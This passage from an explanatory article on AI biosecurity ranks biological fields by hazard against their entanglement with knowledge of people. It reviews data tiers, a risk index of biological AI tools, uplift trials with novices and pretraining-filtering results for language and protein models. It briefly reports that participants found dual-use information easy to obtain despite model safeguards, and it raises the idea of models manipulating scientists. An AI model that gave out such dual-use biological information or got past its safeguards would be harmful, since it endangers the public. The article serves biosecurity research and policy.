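BDL-1 data show what viruses look like, and BDL-2 data add what they do. The main concern shifts from animals to people between BDL-2 and BDL-3. BDL-4 covers variants worse than anything known in nature, from the families most able to cause a pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would tighten access at each step, from no restrictions at BDL-0 to secure research environments for BDL-3 and BDL-4.

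A plain sequence describes a virus, while functional data are measurements that link a biological sequence to what it does. For example, from a table of a thousand versions of a washing-powder enzyme's sequence, a model can learn which versions exist. If the table also includes laboratory measurements of how well each version removes stains in cold water, the model can learn which changes improve the enzyme. Functional data on a virus could similarly teach a model which changes make the virus more dangerous.

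Bloomfield and colleagues rank functional data higher because they think it is hard to predict a virus's behaviour from its genome alone. Whether a virus spreads easily or causes severe disease depends on many complex, noisy interactions inside cells and whole organisms. Functional data are also scarce compared with sequences and structures, and Pannu and colleagues describe this shortage as a barrier to better biological models.

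Functional data is scarce because producing it requires experiments that take money and expertise. This makes it easier to control than computing power and code, which are widely available. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore concentrate on newly created data, and their proposed rules would not restrict what is already public. They would also lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because scientists need to share data quickly in an emergency.

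Most biological data fall into BDL-0 because all the restricted tiers concern viruses, and the highest tiers cover only specific measurements on particular viral families. The human genome, crop genetics, images of cells, the structures of industrial enzymes, and data on soil bacteria and bacteriophages (viruses that infect only bacteria) would all remain open. Bloomfield and colleagues kept the restricted group small because open data speed up research and let other scientists check results.

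### Doubts about the tiers

Data in BDL-0 can still be dangerous. The restricted tiers cover only viruses, so data on dangerous bacteria, fungi and toxins fall into BDL-0 by default. This fits the priority given to pandemics, but it leaves out agents that people have used in attacks. The 2001 letters containing anthrax bacteria killed five people and remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*.

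The order of the tiers is also largely untested. Bloomfield and colleagues call it "a vocabulary and set of hypotheses" for others to check. They cite evidence that two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on virus-related tasks when their developers left viral data out of training. This supports the idea that viral data matter, but it does not show that BDL-3 data add more than BDL-1 data. To find out, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without each type of data and compare what they can do.

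The greatest doubt concerns functional data, because a large enough model might infer much of the same information from sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that several models already use only sequences to predict how well viral variants survive and reproduce, and they cite as an example a 2025 project that used genome models to design new bacteriophages. They accept that the framework would need revision if models generalised this well. BDL-1 data would then be more hazardous than their rank implies, and withholding only the higher tiers would improve safety less than expected.

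The tiers are also hard to apply in practice, because Bloomfield and colleagues define them by what data are "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI. They criticise earlier US policy for making scientists decide whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen, since different people will answer differently. They propose that an independent board translate the tiers into exact rules that name the virus families, the measurements and the quantities of data. Nobody has written those rules yet, so a designer who used the tiers today would have to make many of the decisions personally.

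### An index of biological AI tools

Another approach is to rate the tools that already exist. The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have done this in their Global Risk Index. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the results for 57 state-of-the-art tools:

| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
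| Red | 13 | 23% | High concern, action recommended |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Needs a case-by-case assessment |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% | Less concern at present |

The researchers began with more than 1,100 tools in eight categories. The categories listed in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) include protein engineering, the design of viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells), the prediction of pathogens' properties, and vaccine design. For each of the 57 shortlisted tools, the researchers combined an assessment of the capabilities that could be misused with an assessment of how mature and available the tool was.

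The score reflects availability as well as hazard, so a very capable tool that few people can obtain might score lower than a weaker one that anybody can download. The results also don't mean that a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous, since the 57 scored tools were among the most advanced. The 13 red tools are only about 1% of the original collection, although the team scored only the 57.

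Many of the red tools are easy to get. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), 61.5% of them, or eight of the 13, are fully open-source. Transformer reports that RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and whether it was open-source, so developers do not seem to be withholding the more dangerous tools.

Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that protein engineering had the most tools in need of immediate action. This is weak evidence. They wrote the paper at a hackathon, a short event for building prototypes, and the other categories they attribute to the index do not match Zakaria's. The index does not name its finalists, so outsiders cannot check the count. With only 13 red tools across up to eight categories, one or two different ratings could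 change which category came first. RAND's example of a worrying function is predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity, which has as much to do with virology as with protein engineering.

RAND is building an observatory that will rate new tools as they appear. Zakaria warns that fixed categories can miss risks at the boundaries between them, especially as developers connect biological models to general-purpose AI.

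### Why whole fields are too coarse

The data tiers and the index both suggest that "microbiology" and "protein engineering" are too broad to be the units for this decision. A protein engineer might improve enzymes for detergents, or might study how changes to a dangerous virus's proteins affect its ability to infect people. Microbiologists study cheese, sewage and the ocean floor as well as epidemics. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar distinction among tools. It is concerned with those that help people design or improve biological systems, and largely sets aside those for harmless classification or quality control.

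Even gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new abilities, is mostly uncontroversial. The American Society for Microbiology says that the experiments that raise safety concerns are "an extremely small subset" of this work and that the technique has helped vaccine and cancer research, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*.

It is hard to give a field a single hazard score when some of its data is much more dangerous than the rest. Suppose 1% of a virology archive is BDL-3 or BDL-4 data and the rest is harmless. The archive's average hazard is low, but an AI trained on all of it will learn from the 1% too. A field's most hazardous part is therefore a better guide than its average, unless the designer can remove that part, in which case the average of what remains matters more.

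The table below ranks the same seven fields from most to least hazardous, judging each by its most hazardous part. Like the ranking by entanglement, this one is based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Field | Where the hazard is concentrated | Examples of low-hazard work |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | Functional data on viruses that could cause pandemics | Most bacteriophages, and the history of past outbreaks |
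| Protein engineering | Changes to toxins and to the proteins of dangerous viruses | Industrial enzymes and most protein drugs |
| Immunology | How viral variants escape immunity | Allergies, autoimmune disease and organ transplants |
| Bacteriology | Changes that make bacterial disease more harmful or harder to treat | Soil, ocean and food bacteria |
| Neuropharmacology | Toxins that act on the nervous system | Most research on antidepressants and painkillers |
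| Cancer biology | The modified viruses used in some experimental treatments | Tumour genetics and most drug development |
| Psychiatry | Almost nowhere | Nearly all of it |

Virology comes first because it supplies most of the data in the restricted tiers. The next three fields are close. Protein engineering is second, mainly because its tools can design new things as well as describe existing ones, and partly because of the weak evidence from the index. Immunology is third because, although it studies how the body defends itself, BDL-4 includes measurements of how well antibodies bind to viral variants. If a designer removed the data that immunologists share with virologists, immunology would fall well below bacteriology. Bacteriology is fourth because its worst agents are less likely to cause a modern pandemic, though a designer who worried more about smaller attacks might rank it higher.

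Neuropharmacology ranks lower still because toxins do not spread from person to person. Most of the hazard in cancer biology comes from viruses and proteins that other fields also study, and psychiatry is of almost no use to anyone trying to cause biological harm.

The hazardous part of a field can also be among its most useful. Vaccine developers need to know which viral variants escape antibodies, and the same knowledge could help someone who wanted a vaccine to fail. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND has recommended protecting the same biological tools and datasets that contribute to some of today's most exciting medical advances. Dividing the fields more finely would therefore reduce how much useful knowledge is lost to restrictions, but some would still be lost.

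### How much AI adds to the risk

Ranking fields by hazard matters only if an AI that knows them gives attackers something they did not already have, and experts disagree about how much it would add. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI systems match or exceed experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but that "substantial uncertainty" remains about how much they increase the overall risk. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a more definite warning, from an international consensus of experts, that AI is lowering the expertise needed for misuse.

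Sceptics can point to a large randomised trial in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without instruction on five tasks that together tested the skills needed to produce a virus. All could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off.

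Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, the people with AI came to see AI as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

However, so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could have missed a real effect. The results are consistent with AI making people anywhere from about a quarter as likely to finish to 2.6 times as likely. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range included no benefit. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. AI seems to have helped people get started and make progress, but seldom enough for them to finish.

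The strongest contrary evidence comes from computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. This comparison may favor the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI.

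The AI models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices did not make full use of the models' abilities. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information.

The two studies are compatible because Zhang and colleagues measured whether people could reach the right answer, while Hong and colleagues measured whether they could do the laboratory work. Together they suggest that by mid-2025 AI had made biological knowledge much easier to find and understand but had not done the same for laboratory work. Newer models have long since overtaken those used in both studies. Transformer reports that by December 2025 OpenAI was describing GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices to cause severe biological harm. The laboratory result may therefore have changed, and only another trial could show how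 much.

Evidence about planning has shifted. An earlier RAND study found that the language models then available did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), also published by RAND, argues that newer models already do. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds produced significantly stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they had a leading AI model. However, the trial by Hong and colleagues shows that novices often fail when they have to carry out a plan.

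Another sceptical argument is that knowledge may not be what limits the number of attempts in the formula. US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, which makes it hard to know whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people. If it is not, keeping virology from an AI would prevent fewer attacks than the hazard ranking implies. The opposing view is that people who want to kill on a large scale have so far rarely had the skill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI could give it to them, and that sooner or later one of many malicious people would succeed.

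Nearly all of this evidence concerns language models and novices. Biological AI models might instead increase the harm from a successful attack by helping experts design an agent more harmful than any found in nature. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) judged that using AI to design a new transmissible agent would be "challenging at every phase", from design to building and testing, but that this capability could also have the gravest consequences. In 2025, Pannu and colleagues found no published third-party biosecurity assessments of models trained on biological sequences or structures.

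Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. They thought a disgruntled virologist with AI was more likely to build a weapon than an untrained person was. A restricted scientific AI would be a tool for trained scientists, so the trials with novices may be a poor guide to how dangerous it would be.

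## Where the two rankings oppose each other and where they agree

Virology is near the bottom of the entanglement ranking and at the top of the hazard ranking, while psychiatry is the reverse. Because these two fields were picked for their contrast, they are poor evidence that the rankings are opposed overall, which would mean that a designer could reduce one risk only by accepting more of the other.

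The table below ranks eight fields on both scales, where 1 is the least entangled or least hazardous. The ranks are illustrative judgements.

| Field | Entanglement rank | Hazard rank | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial enzymes | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Plant biology | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Virology | 3 | 8 | −5 | 25 |
| Bacteriology | 4 | 7 | −3 | 9 |
| Immunology | 5 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
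| Cancer biology | 6 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Neuropharmacology | 7 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Psychiatry | 8 | 2 | 6 | 36 |

Some positions differ from the earlier seven-field tables. Industrial enzymes replace the whole field of protein engineering, and plant biology is new. Bacteriology here means mainly the study of bacteria that cause disease. Controlling those diseases depends on how people use antibiotics, so bacteriology moves just above virology in entanglement, though the two are still nearly tied.

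Hazardous knowledge that several fields share now counts only towards its main field. Data on how viruses escape antibodies therefore count towards virology, which puts immunology below bacteriology. Cancer biology drops to last place because most of its hazard came from viruses and proteins that other fields study. Psychiatry is barely above it, and only because psychiatrists also study sedatives and other drugs that act on the brain.

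### How strongly the rankings disagree

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is +1 if they put everything in the same order, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and around 0 if they have no overall relationship. When there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Here d is the difference between a field's two ranks, and n is the number of fields. Squaring the differences makes them all positive and gives more weight to large disagreements. For eight fields, the squared differences would add up to 0 if the rankings were identical and 168 if they were exactly reversed, and random rankings would average 84. The actual total is 108, so:

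ρ = 1 − (6 × 108) / (8 × 63) = 1 − 648/504 ≈ −0.29

The rankings tend to oppose each other, but only weakly. If the eight fields were shuffled at random, the correlation would be at least this far from zero about half the time. Most of the opposition comes from virology, cancer biology and psychiatry, which contribute 86 of the 108 points.

The correlation changes to exactly −1 if the list leaves out industrial enzymes, plant biology and cancer biology. The remaining five fields, in order of entanglement, are virology, bacteriology, immunology, neuropharmacology and psychiatry, and their new hazard ranks are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The squared differences between the two sets of ranks add up to 40, so the correlation is 1 − 240/120 = −1.

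Of the 56 ways to choose five fields from the eight, only this one produces a perfect inversion. It depends on the near-tie between virology and bacteriology, and swapping their entanglement ranks would change the correlation to −0.9. Other selections give the opposite result. For example, industrial enzymes, plant biology and neuropharmacology are in the same order on both scales, so their correlation is +1.

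Across the seven fields in the earlier tables, the two rankings have a correlation of about −0.79, much closer to an inversion. One reason is that those tables list protein engineering as a single field, ranked by its most hazardous part. This put it last for entanglement and second for hazard, although industrial enzymes, another part of the field, are fairly low on both.

A designer choosing between two fields may find it more useful to compare the fields in pairs. The eight fields form 28 pairs. In 17 of them, the less entangled field is the more hazardous one, so the designer has to decide which risk matters more. In the other 11, one field is lower on both scales. For example, industrial enzymes are less entangled and less hazardous than virology, so both kinds of safety researcher would prefer to teach an AI about enzymes.

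### Fields that are low on both scales

An AI can improve an enzyme for washing powder without any facts about people, and the enzyme cannot spread from person to person. Industrial enzymes still rank as more hazardous than cancer biology and psychiatry, because a model that learns to design enzymes also learns something about designing proteins in general.

Much of structural biology, which works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other molecules, is similar. The shape of a tomato protein reveals nothing about persuasion and would be of little use to an attacker. The structures of some viral proteins are exceptions. Bloomfield and colleagues include them, whether measured or predicted by a model, in the lowest of their proposed tiers of restricted data.

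Plant biology is also mostly harmless, but it covers crop diseases, and Pannu and colleagues include large plant outbreaks among their priorities. An AI could learn a lot about photosynthesis, roots and drought without learning much about such outbreaks.

These low-risk areas probably make up most of biology. Pannu and colleagues say that scientists can do almost all biological research with minimal risk to society. Similarly, Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) say in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* that most biological AI models developed so far pose no substantial risk. They therefore expect only a small fraction of models to need the review they propose, in which experts would assess a model's risks and benefits before anyone builds it.

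### Drugs that act on the brain

Neuropharmacology is the second most entangled field, and its hazard is in the middle of the range because governments have tried to make weapons from the kinds of drugs it studies. Crowley and Dando (2025), in *Preventing Weaponization of CNS-acting Chemicals*, examine chemicals that act on the central nervous system (CNS). They are concerned that well-intended research on brain disorders could help someone develop new weapons for use in war or against civilians.

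According to Espona (2026), in a review also titled *Preventing Weaponisation of CNS-acting Chemicals*, some of these programmes aimed to incapacitate people psychologically as well as physically. The book covers familiar drug classes such as opioids and psychedelics. States have used some of these drugs in operations and developed others as weapons, but Espona notes that the most alarming possibilities are still largely theoretical.

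The best-known case is the 2002 Moscow theatre siege, which Russia ended with such chemicals. The siege left 129 hostages dead, according to a US State Department statement that LatestLY quoted.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 member states, bans chemical weapons but lets governments use some toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control. The United States had long worried that some countries were using this exemption to hide weapons work. In December 2021, member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, adopted *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). This decision rules out law enforcement as a justification for using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system.

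The OPCW's scientific advisers had distinguished these chemicals from riot control agents, which mainly irritate the senses for a short time (OPCW, 2021). Some medicines that doctors consider safe under controlled conditions can have a very low safety margin as an aerosol. The decision had 52 co-sponsors and passed by 85 votes to 10. The US State Department said it led the effort partly because of concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing such chemicals for offensive purposes.

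Russia voted against the decision. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, objected that the text did not say which chemicals it covered, and that about 10,000 such substances had uses in agriculture, medicine and elsewhere, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. Russia had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the lack of a list would also be a problem for anyone choosing training data. The decision restricts only one way of using a very broad class of chemicals, so a designer could not use it to separate hazardous drug data from the rest.

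A ranking of biological hazards can include drugs, even though they are chemicals, because chemical and biological weapons lie on a single spectrum, according to the Royal Society's *The Chemical Weapons Convention and convergent trends* (2013). Nerve agents are at one end, bacteria and viruses are at the other, and incapacitating chemicals and toxins from living things are in between.

This choice strongly affects the correlation. If neuropharmacology counted as the least hazardous of the eight fields, because its products are not biological, the correlation would strengthen from −0.29 to −0.55. If it counted as the most hazardous, because the designer feared poisoning more than pandemics, the correlation would almost disappear, at −0.07. It is ranked in the middle because these chemicals have killed many people at once but cannot spread by themselves as a virus can.

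### Epidemiology

Epidemiology, the study of how disease spreads through a population, also tends to be high on both scales. A simple formula for the spread of an infection shows why:

R = c × p × t

R, the average number of people each infected person infects, is the product of c, the number of people they meet per day, p, the chance of infecting someone at each meeting, and t, the number of days they are infectious. Suppose an infected person meets 10 people a day for 5 days and has a 4% chance of infecting each one. R is then 2, and the outbreak grows. If people halve their contacts, R falls to 1, as it would if the virus became half as infectious.

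An AI given only case counts could not tell these two explanations apart. To learn from an outbreak how infectious a virus is, it would also need data on people's behavior, such as how often they travel and whether they stay home when ill. Epidemiology routinely uses both kinds of data, which makes the field hard to split.

The hazard comes from data about the virus, such as transmission rates linked to particular viral variants, which Bloomfield and colleagues put in their second-highest tier. Epidemiology's entanglement is milder than psychiatry's because most of the behaviour it studies is that of crowds rather than individuals. But epidemiologists also ask people why they refuse vaccines or ignore official advice, and the answers would be useful to a manipulator. Epidemiology might rank between cancer biology and neuropharmacology for entanglement and close to immunology for hazard.

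### Why the rankings oppose each other at all

Many fields break the pattern, but virology and psychiatry fit it well, mainly because scientists can study a pathogen as a collection of molecules. They can describe its genes, its proteins and how it enters a cell without mentioning what anybody thinks. Once inside a person's cells, a virus copies itself in the same way whether or not that person trusts doctors.

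Harming someone's body doesn't require understanding their mind, either. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical by its "chemical action on life processes", which doesn't depend on what the victim believes. An attacker who spreads a disease doesn't need to know who the victims are. But manipulation works through what people believe and want, so a manipulator who knows nothing about the victim's mind will probably fail.

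AI sharpens the contrast because a model can now learn about molecules without reading anything people wrote about them. *Without safeguards, AI-Biology integration risks accelerating future pandemics* (Wang, Huot and colleagues, 2026) describes protein models that learn from millions of natural sequences and can then design and improve working proteins with minimal human input.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes the risks of language models, which might make existing knowledge available to more people, from those of tools trained on biological data, which might increase the greatest harm a skilled attacker could cause. Sandbrink stressed that many of these risks were still speculative. If the distinction is right, though, some of the AIs that know least about people could contribute to the worst biological attacks.

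The emphasis on pandemics strengthens the pattern. Microbes cause pandemics and have no minds, so a scale that gives extra weight to pandemics will tend to put the study of microbes at the top.

This explanation shows why a field can be very hazardous without revealing anything about minds, and why a field about minds need not be hazardous. It gives no reason to expect a field unrelated to minds to be hazardous, and most such fields are not. The study of tomato roots, for example, is as unrelated to minds as virology is, but it is much less hazardous.

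Knowledge of people can also contribute to biological harm indirectly. Sandbrink suggests that language models could help radicalise and recruit people, or manipulate scientists into sharing samples of pathogens. He also notes that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret held back the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes, and a better understanding of people might have made that coordination easier. Counting these possibilities would raise psychiatry's hazard and weaken the inversion. But the same skills would help with almost any crime, and someone would still have to know the biology.

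### Dividing the fields more finely

The hazardous part of a field may be tiny. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a widely used protein database comes from viruses. The database has about 50 million entries, each representing a cluster of similar proteins.

| Source of the proteins | Share of entries |
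|---|---|
| All viruses | 0.878% |
| Virus families that infect organisms with complex cells, such as animals and plants | 0.264% |
| Virus families that infect humans | 0.113% |

Only about one entry in 900 comes from a family of viruses that infects humans. This count is a rough measure of the hazard, because it includes many viruses that cause only mild illness and leaves out bacterial toxins and other dangerous proteins that do not come from viruses.

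Maiwald and colleagues tested whether removing viral proteins, a small share of the training data, makes protein models worse at predicting other proteins. Models trained without viral proteins were worse at predicting them than models trained on all the data, but almost exactly as good at predicting others. When the team removed only some families of viruses, most of the loss was confined to those families. They tested one model design and measured its predictions rather than its ability to cause harm, but the results suggest that an AI can learn most of protein science without learning much about dangerous viruses.

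Protein models also seem to represent viral proteins as a distinct group. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) examined how these models represent proteins as points in a space with many dimensions. A flat boundary in that space can separate viral proteins from those of cellular organisms, even in ESM3-open, whose developers left viral sequences out of its training. A designer might use this boundary to help find viral data in a mixed collection. However, it doesn't separate dangerous proteins from safe ones, so proteins from harmless viruses that infect only bacteria would be on the same side as those from dangerous viruses.

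The unit could also be a task instead of a dataset. Hanke and colleagues point out that developers often build a biological model for a single purpose, which they know before they start. A model that predicts which mutations help a virus escape immunity and a model that identifies viruses in sewage both belong to virology, but the first is much more hazardous.

Smaller units make it possible to sort the material within each field:

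| | Low hazard | Higher hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Low entanglement** | Industrial enzymes, most plant biology, tumour genetics, most viruses of bacteria | Functional data on viruses that could cause pandemics, changes to toxins |
| **High entanglement** | Talking therapies, interviews with cancer patients, surveys about vaccines | Some research on incapacitating drugs, outbreak data that combine viral variants with human behaviour |

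Cancer biology as a whole ranks sixth of eight fields for entanglement, but without the clinical interviews and studies of smoking, it belongs in the same group as industrial enzymes.

If a designer divides biology into small enough pieces, the two risks could be almost uncorrelated even if no piece carried both. Suppose there are 1,000 equal pieces, each marked as hazardous or not and as entangled or not. Ten are hazardous, a different 100 are entangled, and the remaining 890 are neither. The correlation between the two labels is only about −0.03 because so many pieces are neither. The designer could teach all 890 without increasing either risk much. The two concerns would conflict only over the other 110, where a designer worried about misuse would withhold the 10 hazardous pieces and one worried about misalignment would withhold the 100 entangled ones.

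Those numbers are invented, and real data would be harder to sort. Some of it would be both hazardous and entangled, such as a study of which drugs leave people confused or unable to resist. Such a study is hazardous because of what it reveals about the drugs' effects on the mind, so dividing the data further would not separate the two risks.

The form of the data matters too. Maiwald and colleagues worked with protein sequences, which are clearly labeled by organism. A virology paper may contain a harmless history of an outbreak and a hazardous measurement on the same page, and sorting papers by topic would not remove the traces of the people who wrote them.

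## Leaving a field out of the training data

If the hazardous part of a field is small, a designer can try to delete it from the training data. This is called data filtering, and several developers of language models and biological models already do it. Training a model to refuse questions about a subject leaves the knowledge in the model, so a model that never saw the material should be able to reveal much less.

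The same procedure could in principle remove psychiatry instead of virology. But the experiments described below removed material on viruses, weapons-related biology, or medicine. None tried to remove knowledge of people, so a designer worried about misalignment has much less evidence to go on than one worried about misuse.

### How filtering works

Filtering has five steps. Developers define the unwanted domain, label the data, remove the data labeled as part of that domain, train a model on the rest, and measure what the model lost inside and outside the domain. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) followed all five steps with language models, aiming for a model that knew little about biological threats but was otherwise normal.

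The researchers defined the domain with an existing public test and 24,453 documents on the same topics. The test's multiple-choice questions cover harmless knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge. This stand-in makes it possible to study filtering without handling anything truly dangerous, but a model could do badly on the test and still know something dangerous.

Labelling is harder, because a modern training set has hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read. O'Brien and colleagues began with a list of keywords that another AI model drew up from the 24,453 documents. Documents with at least two of the keywords went on to a second check, and the other 91.58% stayed in the training data. Keywords are a crude test, since a page about washing salad may mention pathogens. The second check used a classifier, a small model that had learned from 198,184 examples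 to tell threat-related biology from ordinary biology and other text. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

Any labelling method will miss some hazardous documents and wrongly flag some harmless ones. When hazardous documents are rare, most of what it flags can be harmless. Suppose 10,000 documents in a million are hazardous, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It will remove 9,000 hazardous documents and 19,800 harmless ones, so more than two-thirds of the documents it removes are harmless. It will also miss 1,000 hazardous documents. A stricter setting would catch more of those but remove even more harmless text.

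O'Brien and colleagues chose to delete too much rather than too little. Their stronger filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords flagged. It removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a final stage, when developers add more specialised and high-quality text. A weaker filter removed only 4.96% in the final stage, because it used the classifier there, which cleared nearly half of the flagged documents.

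The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on filtered data and one on the full data. Each was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Filtering left less text, so the team repeated a little of it to give the filtered models the same total. Otherwise, any gap in their knowledge might have come from less training.

Measuring how much the filtered models had lost inside the domain was difficult because some test questions could be answered without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest of the four options would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. They also made a harder version that scored each answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options. On this version the filtered models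 did about as well as chance.

To measure losses outside the domain, the team used a general test covering 53 subjects that excluded the most closely related parts of biology, a separate test of ordinary school and college biology, and several tests of common sense and reading. They observed no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models were fairly weak for their time, and the team acknowledged that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests do not detect.

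O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false knowledge. They had an AI model rewrite the biology documents with errors, then added the rewritten versions to the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the test. The team suspects that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

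Filtering keeps a model from learning certain material in training, but it does not stop the model from understanding that material in text it is given. The filtered models could still answer questions about threat-related biology when given the relevant passage. The same would presumably be true of a model that was trained without any psychology but could read its users' messages.

### Protein and genome models without viruses

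Developers of biological models can label their training data more easily, because biological databases usually record which organism a sequence came from. The developers of the protein-generating model ESM3 left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for its open version. Maiwald and colleagues report that this made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little change for other proteins. The ESM3 team had also trained a matching version on unfiltered data, so the filtering probably caused the difference.

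Evo 2 learns from DNA instead of proteins. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes training it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from every domain of life. The researchers left out the genomes of viruses that infect organisms with complex cells but kept bacteriophages.

The team used two tests to check whether the exclusion had worked. The first measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next letter. DNA has four letters, so a model that had learned nothing would score about 4, and one that predicted every letter correctly with certainty would score 1. Evo 2's perplexity was high on the excluded viral genomes. The second test compared Evo 2's plausibility ratings for mutated proteins from human viruses with laboratory measurements of how well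 those proteins worked. The team found no correlation, although the model did well on the same test with bacterial and human proteins.

These results are consistent with the filter working, but they don't show how much it contributed. Viral proteins might be harder to predict anyway, and, as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have predicted them if it had trained on them.

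Maiwald and colleagues ran the missing comparison on a different model, the widely used protein model ESM-2, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one version on the full database and others on filtered copies. Each broader filter removed everything the narrower ones did and more. Three of the filters matched the groups in the earlier table, from the 0.11% of entries that come from viruses infecting humans to the 0.88% that come from all viruses. The broadest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins in other organisms, which raised the total removed to 4.8%.

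Even a well-labelled domain has unclear boundaries. More than four-fifths of what the broadest filter removed came from non-viral organisms with proteins resembling viral ones.

ESM-2 learns by guessing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that the developers have hidden from it. Its loss measures how badly it guesses:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of hidden amino acids, pᵢ is the probability the model gave the correct one in case i, and ln is the natural logarithm. The result is in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. There are 20 standard amino acids, so a model that gave each the same probability would have a loss of ln 20, or about 3 nats. A perfect model would have a loss of zero.

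On non-viral proteins, filtering changed the loss by no more than 0.008 nats at any size. If a model gives the correct amino acid a probability of 20%, a loss increase of 0.008 nats would lower that to about 19.8%.

The second test used laboratory measurements of how thousands of small mutations affect particular proteins. A good model should rank the mutations in roughly the order of their measured effects. Maiwald and colleagues scored the match between the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation, the measure used above to compare the two rankings of fields. In the third test, the model had to predict which parts of a folded protein touch despite being far apart in its sequence. The table shows how filtering out all viral proteins changed the scores on viral proteins.

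| Model size | Rank correlation on mutations | Correct predictions of contact |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters | No clear change | −1.58 percentage points |
| 650 million parameters | −0.068 | −1.70 percentage points |
| 3 billion parameters | −0.124 | −2.80 percentage points |

The filter had a greater effect on larger models, which would otherwise have been better at predicting the effects of viral mutations. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196, while the filtered model's rose by only 0.071. This was about 36% of the unfiltered model's gain, with a plausible range of 13% to 60%. On other proteins, the two models improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231. The larger filtered models even became slightly better at predicting contacts in non-viral proteins.

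This helps designers, because a safeguard that weakened as models grew would soon be useless. But the damage varied widely between virus families. Among families with enough proteins to compare, retroviruses, which include HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the damage to the largest model's predictions of hidden amino acids.

The mutation test had a similar pattern. It used 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins. On the six sets from retroviruses, the correlation fell by an average of 0.342. Those six account for a little over half of the total decline. Retroviruses were also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that filtering had any effect on this test. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by only 0.018.

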